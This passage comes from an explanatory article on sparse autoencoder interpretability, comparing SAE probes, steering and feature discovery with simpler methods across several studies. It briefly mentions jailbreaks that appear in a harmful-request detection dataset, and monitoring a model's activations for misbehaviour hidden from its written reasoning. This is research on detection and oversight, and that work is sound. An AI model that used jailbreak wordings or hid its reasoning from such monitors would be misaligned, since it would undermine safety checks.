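Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also expected SAE probes to do well on unfamiliar data, because a probe with only a few features should have less room to learn accidental patterns in its training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public data set with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. Other examples contained a harmful-looking request but asked only for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The 3,850 examples for the main test came from other data sets and used different jailbreaks and ways of making requests innocent.

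Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature did worse, though training the SAEs further on chat data helped. Probes with five or more SAE features were almost perfect on familiar data, but they transferred less well than ordinary probes, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team also fitted probes to the full reconstructions, and these probes generally did only slightly worse than probes on the original activations. The reconstructions therefore kept most of the information about harmful intent. Limiting the probe to a few features caused larger losses, so the main failure was in concept recovery.

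The team then made SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and other failures, including negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models.

In an online exchange about the results, Marks, lead author on "Sparse Feature Circuits", objected that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few human-understandable concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. The DeepMind researchers wrote in their report that they had also become less sure that an ideal SAE should do better.

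Another reader suggested that the model might have its own concept, which correlates at 0.98 with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. An SAE that found the model's concept would describe the model correctly but be slightly less accurate on the benchmark. This reader proposed that it would be fairer to test how well the features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly processed.

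One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so if ordinary probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the explanation. This argument is convincing for anyone who needs a detector. But the result is much weaker evidence about whether the features describe the model well. Checking that would need a test like the one about refusals.

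### When the original activations aren't enough

The objection to readouts fails when the user wants a finding about features. Suppose a probe with weights $w$ detects some variable, and the user wants to know which features it depends on. Its score on an activation splits into one part per feature:

$$w^\top x=\sum_i z_i\,(w^\top d_i)+w^\top b_{\text{dec}}+w^\top\varepsilon.$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the SAE's reconstruction error. The features explain less of the score when more of it comes from the last term.

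A probe that measures tense by reading the second number of the activation (2.0, −0.5) gives a score of −0.5. With the ReLU version of the made-up SAE, the future-tense feature contributes −0.4 of that score and the error contributes −0.1. With the TopK version, the error contributes the whole score. The probe works equally well in both cases because it uses the original activation, but only the ReLU SAE lets the user explain the score in terms of features.

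A probe refitted on the reconstructions can be decomposed into features with no error term, because the reconstructions consist only of features. Readout preservation then measures how closely the refitted probe matches the original.

The objection also fails if the user has kept only the codes, perhaps to save space. A GPT-2 small activation takes 1,536 bytes per token at 16 bits per number. A code with 32 active features out of 16,384 takes about 120 bytes, if each active feature needs 14 bits for its position and 16 for its value. Someone who stores only the codes for a billion tokens and later thinks of a new variable must run the model again to recover the activations.

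### The case for clean concepts

A list of features is of little use if nobody knows what they mean. Marks gives an example from "Sparse Feature Circuits" with the same kind of classifier as in the SCR test, one that predicts professions but relies partly on gender. A person reads through the features the classifier uses, recognises those related to gender and switches them off. This requires no examples labelled by gender, but a person must be able to tell what the features mean.

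Marks considers this a better test of interpretability than probes that merely use fewer features. He also acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words from the text worked well, which suggests the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, since people could put the same effort into collecting labelled data. The example therefore shows what clean concepts make possible, but not that they are often the best option.

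In another example, from DeepMind's own project, researchers were checking which features best separated harmful from harmless requests when they noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The correction probably helped the ordinary probes too, so the comparison somewhat understates how useful the SAE was.

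Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in CoLA, a standard data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it did not match the labels were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the vote differed from the label for a quarter of them. On sentences with disputed labels, the single feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did.

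But logistic regression also exposed the bad labels once the researchers looked at where its predictions disagreed with them. In another data set, both methods revealed that AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. The SAE's remaining advantage is that it separates several patterns so that a person can inspect each one, whereas an ordinary probe combines them into one direction.

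### From clear features to useful ones

Steering is a harder test of whether understanding a feature lets someone use it. A user steers a model by strengthening a feature while the model writes, to make the feature's concept appear in the text. An accurately described feature can still fail this test, because the description covers the inputs that activate the feature, while steering depends on how the feature affects the output.

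*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares ways of steering. The user gives the model an instruction and a concept, such as "where should I visit today?" and the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

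$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}.$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. An answer that keeps repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore gets no credit for including the concept.

SAEs did worse than both prompting (asking the model to include the concept) and fine-tuning. They were also worse at detecting the benchmark's 500 concepts than four simpler methods, including logistic regression.

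Prompting is hard to beat because companies train chat models to follow instructions. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific question: whether SAEs with clearer features steer better than other SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six sparsity levels, and scored each SAE on description with SAEBench and on steering with AxBench.

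Kendall's $\tau$ between the SAEs' description and steering scores was 0.298. This is the share of all SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The SAE with the better description score was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

The link depended heavily on how many features were active:

| Average number of active features | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
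|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the first is clearly different from zero. The figures average 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The evidence that clearer features steer better among equally sparse SAEs is therefore weak.

The study doesn't quite test whether concept recovery helps. Steering depends directly on the decoder's directions, but description scores don't depend on them at all, as Chanin's shuffled SAEs showed. Each SAE also had its own 100 concepts, so some may have had easier ones. The study does show that a good description score is a poor reason to expect good steering.

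### Choosing features by what they do

In a 2025 reply to AxBench, Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs steer well if the user picks the right features. They distinguished features that mainly track patterns in the input from features that have an understandable effect on the output, and proposed a score for finding the second kind. Wang and colleagues tested this score against their own method, which strengthens each feature and measures how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens change.

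| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Arad and colleagues' output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in next-token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing features with the output score raised average steering scores by 71–80%. Wang and colleagues report that the newer method improved on the output score by 52.5%, but the averages in the table imply about 30%. Part of this improvement may come from their procedure, which tries several groups of features and keeps the one that steers best. Even so, the highest score was only 0.4 out of 2.

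Wang and colleagues also conclude that interpretability stops mattering among the features that steer best. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.069 between description scores and the percentage by which selection improved steering. But a less clear SAE can improve by a larger percentage and still steer worse. Suppose selection raises a clear SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less clear one's from 0.10 to 0.25. The less clear SAE improves by 150% and the clear one by 100%, yet the clear one steers better both before and after selection. The correlation shows only that clear SAEs don't benefit more from selection.

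In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) identify the labels as another weakness in the original comparison. AxBench labelled features with descriptions that a language model had written. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that were often active in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, left out rare tags, applied a minimum output score and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

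On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning but worse than prompting. The gap with prompting mostly disappeared in scores for whether the text included the concept. Surprisingly, removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. Features that matched the tags well usually also affected the output in the expected way.

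Part of the improvement came from easier concepts, since prompting also did better with these tags. Still, the result is good evidence that accurate labels help. Output scores had a much larger effect in Wang and colleagues' data, which may be because they started with 100 random features per SAE, many of which probably had poor descriptions or little effect. Jørgensen and Hansen had already discarded most such features when they matched features to tags, so the output score had less to improve.

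In a preliminary report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. Someone who wants to steer therefore needs both a correct label for the feature and evidence of how it affects the output.

### Features for facts and features for operations

A feature can have a clear meaning and a strong effect but still be hard to steer with, because its effect changes with the context. In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-2B by removing one feature at a time from the reconstruction in many contexts and recording how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. If removing a feature always changes the scores in the same direction, a user can treat that feature as a reliable control. One of their measures of this consistency was the average cosine similarity between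 the changes in different contexts.

They expected features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, to behave differently from features tied to operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. A copying feature should raise the score for "apple" when the model copies "apple", and the score for "car" when it copies "car". The feature does the same job both times, but the two changes in scores point in different directions and may have a similarity near zero.

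The features for facts came from RAVEL's city and country task. The features for operations came from copying, assigning labels, applying made-up rules, and translation, though translation also draws on the model's knowledge of words. The table combines three kinds of SAE and leaves out features with too few usable contexts.

| Effect of removing the feature | Tied to facts | Tied to operations |
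|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Opposite directions, or several separate ones | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Diffuse, or no clear pattern | 8,549 (80.4%) | 233 (97.5%) |

Features for facts had more orderly effects than features for operations such as copying, but hardly any feature of either kind changed the output in one consistent direction. Strengthening a "France" feature might make "France" more likely in one sentence and French-language words more likely in another. For operations such as copying, a user would probably have to adapt the intervention to the prompt.

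The comparison is somewhat uneven. Hoang and colleagues chose the features for operations because they were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the correct answer, but chose the features for facts by training a mask to edit a particular attribute. Features that are active almost everywhere may have diffuse effects for reasons unrelated to copying. Some also count more than once in the table because they appeared in several tasks. All the results come from one layer of one model.

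A clear description of a feature isn't enough to control what the model says. "Copies the earlier word" may accurately describe what a feature does, but it doesn't give the user a fixed direction that makes the model say what they want.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

Someone who already knows which concept to detect or produce can usually do without an SAE. Peng and colleagues think this explains most of the disappointing results, because the researchers in those tests had chosen the concept in advance. They argue that SAEs are more promising for discovering concepts that researchers don't yet know to look for.

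For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on news headlines. The method that Peng and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe those features.
4. Label headlines directly for each described concept, and check whether the concept really predicts clicks.

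In the work they describe, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, common word sequences or asking a language model for ideas. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Others have used similar methods to compare models and to study the human preferences used in training. One study found that people's recorded choices often favoured toxic responses.

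Because of the last step, features can be less accurate for discovery than for detection. A feature that misses half the headlines about protests would be a poor detector of protests, but it may still suggest that protests matter. Once someone has labelled the headlines directly, the feature's mistakes no longer affect the result.

This protects against wrong suggestions but not missing ones. If the SAE has no usable feature for sarcasm, sarcasm never reaches the last step. Checking readout preservation can help detect such gaps. If a probe on the original representations predicts clicks much better than a probe on the reconstructions, the SAE has lost something relevant. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the relevant features have a clear meaning.

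The distinction between known and unknown concepts also doesn't fully determine where SAEs are useful. Jørgensen and Hansen improved steering with known concepts, and Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may become useful for known concepts. Simpler methods can also work for discovery. Marks notes that semantic search, which finds texts with similar meanings, was a good alternative to SAEs in a model-auditing exercise. The case for using SAEs for discovery is promising, but it needs the same strong comparisons that showed the weakness of SAE probes.

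### Matching the goal to the use

These results favour deciding case by case whether to put readouts or clean concepts first, depending on what would make the user's result wrong.

| Use | Goal to put first | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering concepts in data | Concept recovery | Label new data for each proposed concept and repeat the analysis without the SAE |
| Detecting a known variable | Readout preservation, if the detector must use the SAE | Compare with the best probe on the original activations, including on unfamiliar data |
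| Steering | Concept recovery, plus a reliable effect on the output | Steer on new prompts and compare with prompting and fine-tuning |
| Analysing a circuit | Behaviour preservation on the task | Splice in the SAE without error terms, then remove the proposed features together |

For discovery, a user can also plant a known pattern and see whether the SAE reveals it. DeepMind's question marks were an accidental version of this test. The user could add question marks to one class on purpose and ask a colleague who doesn't know about the change to find the difference from the feature descriptions. Repeating this with subtler patterns would show what kinds of concepts the SAE tends to miss.

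Confirming a discovery about a model takes more than confirming one about data. Peng and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of how a model writes rhyming couplets. A feature for "rabbit" was active after the first line, which ended in "grab it", suggesting that the model had chosen its rhyme before writing the second line. Labelling more poems couldn't confirm this, because the claim is about what the model was doing, so the researchers had to intervene on the model, as they would in circuit analysis.

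Most people who want a detector should start with an ordinary probe. If they have reason to use the SAE, the relevant comparison is with the best alternative method, chosen before looking at the test data. A low average readout distortion can't replace that comparison, because the readout of the variable they care about may still have become worse.

Steering depends more on behaviour preservation with some methods than with others. Jørgensen and Hansen add the SAE's error back after changing a feature, and Wang and colleagues add the feature's direction straight to the original activation. Neither method makes the model run on a flawed reconstruction, so a high output KL does not rule out good steering. If the edited reconstruction replaces the activation, its errors affect every answer. Either way, the user should check the effect in varied contexts, because an average can include prompts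 where steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

Hoang and colleagues provide a useful test for circuits. They removed all the features they had linked to a task and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size and similar activity, using 20 such sets. On prompts that the model had answered correctly, removing the nine linked features of a TopK SAE cut labeling accuracy to 18.4%, while removing nine random ones left it at 93.6% on average.

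The same test can show that a proposed set of features explains little. For copying with a ReLU SAE, accuracy fell only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random features. Hoang and colleagues kept the SAE's error in place throughout, so even the large drops don't show that the features are enough to perform the task, which splicing without the error would test. Concept recovery comes next, because people can't follow a circuit whose features they don't understand.

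### Anthropic's new priorities

Recent changes in priorities at the large laboratories affect which of these uses people work on. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described how Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

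Two of Anthropic's priorities correspond to uses in the table. The first is monitoring a model's activations for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning. This is detection when the team knows what to look for, and an ordinary probe may be enough. The second is investigating why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what it was "thinking" or what in the context influenced it. This requires discovery first, then tests of whether the suspected features affected the behaviour.

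The change therefore gives no general reason to put readouts or clean concepts first. But at least for teams with these priorities, it weakens the case for judging an SAE by how completely it describes a model and strengthens the case for testing it on the specific task it will be used for.
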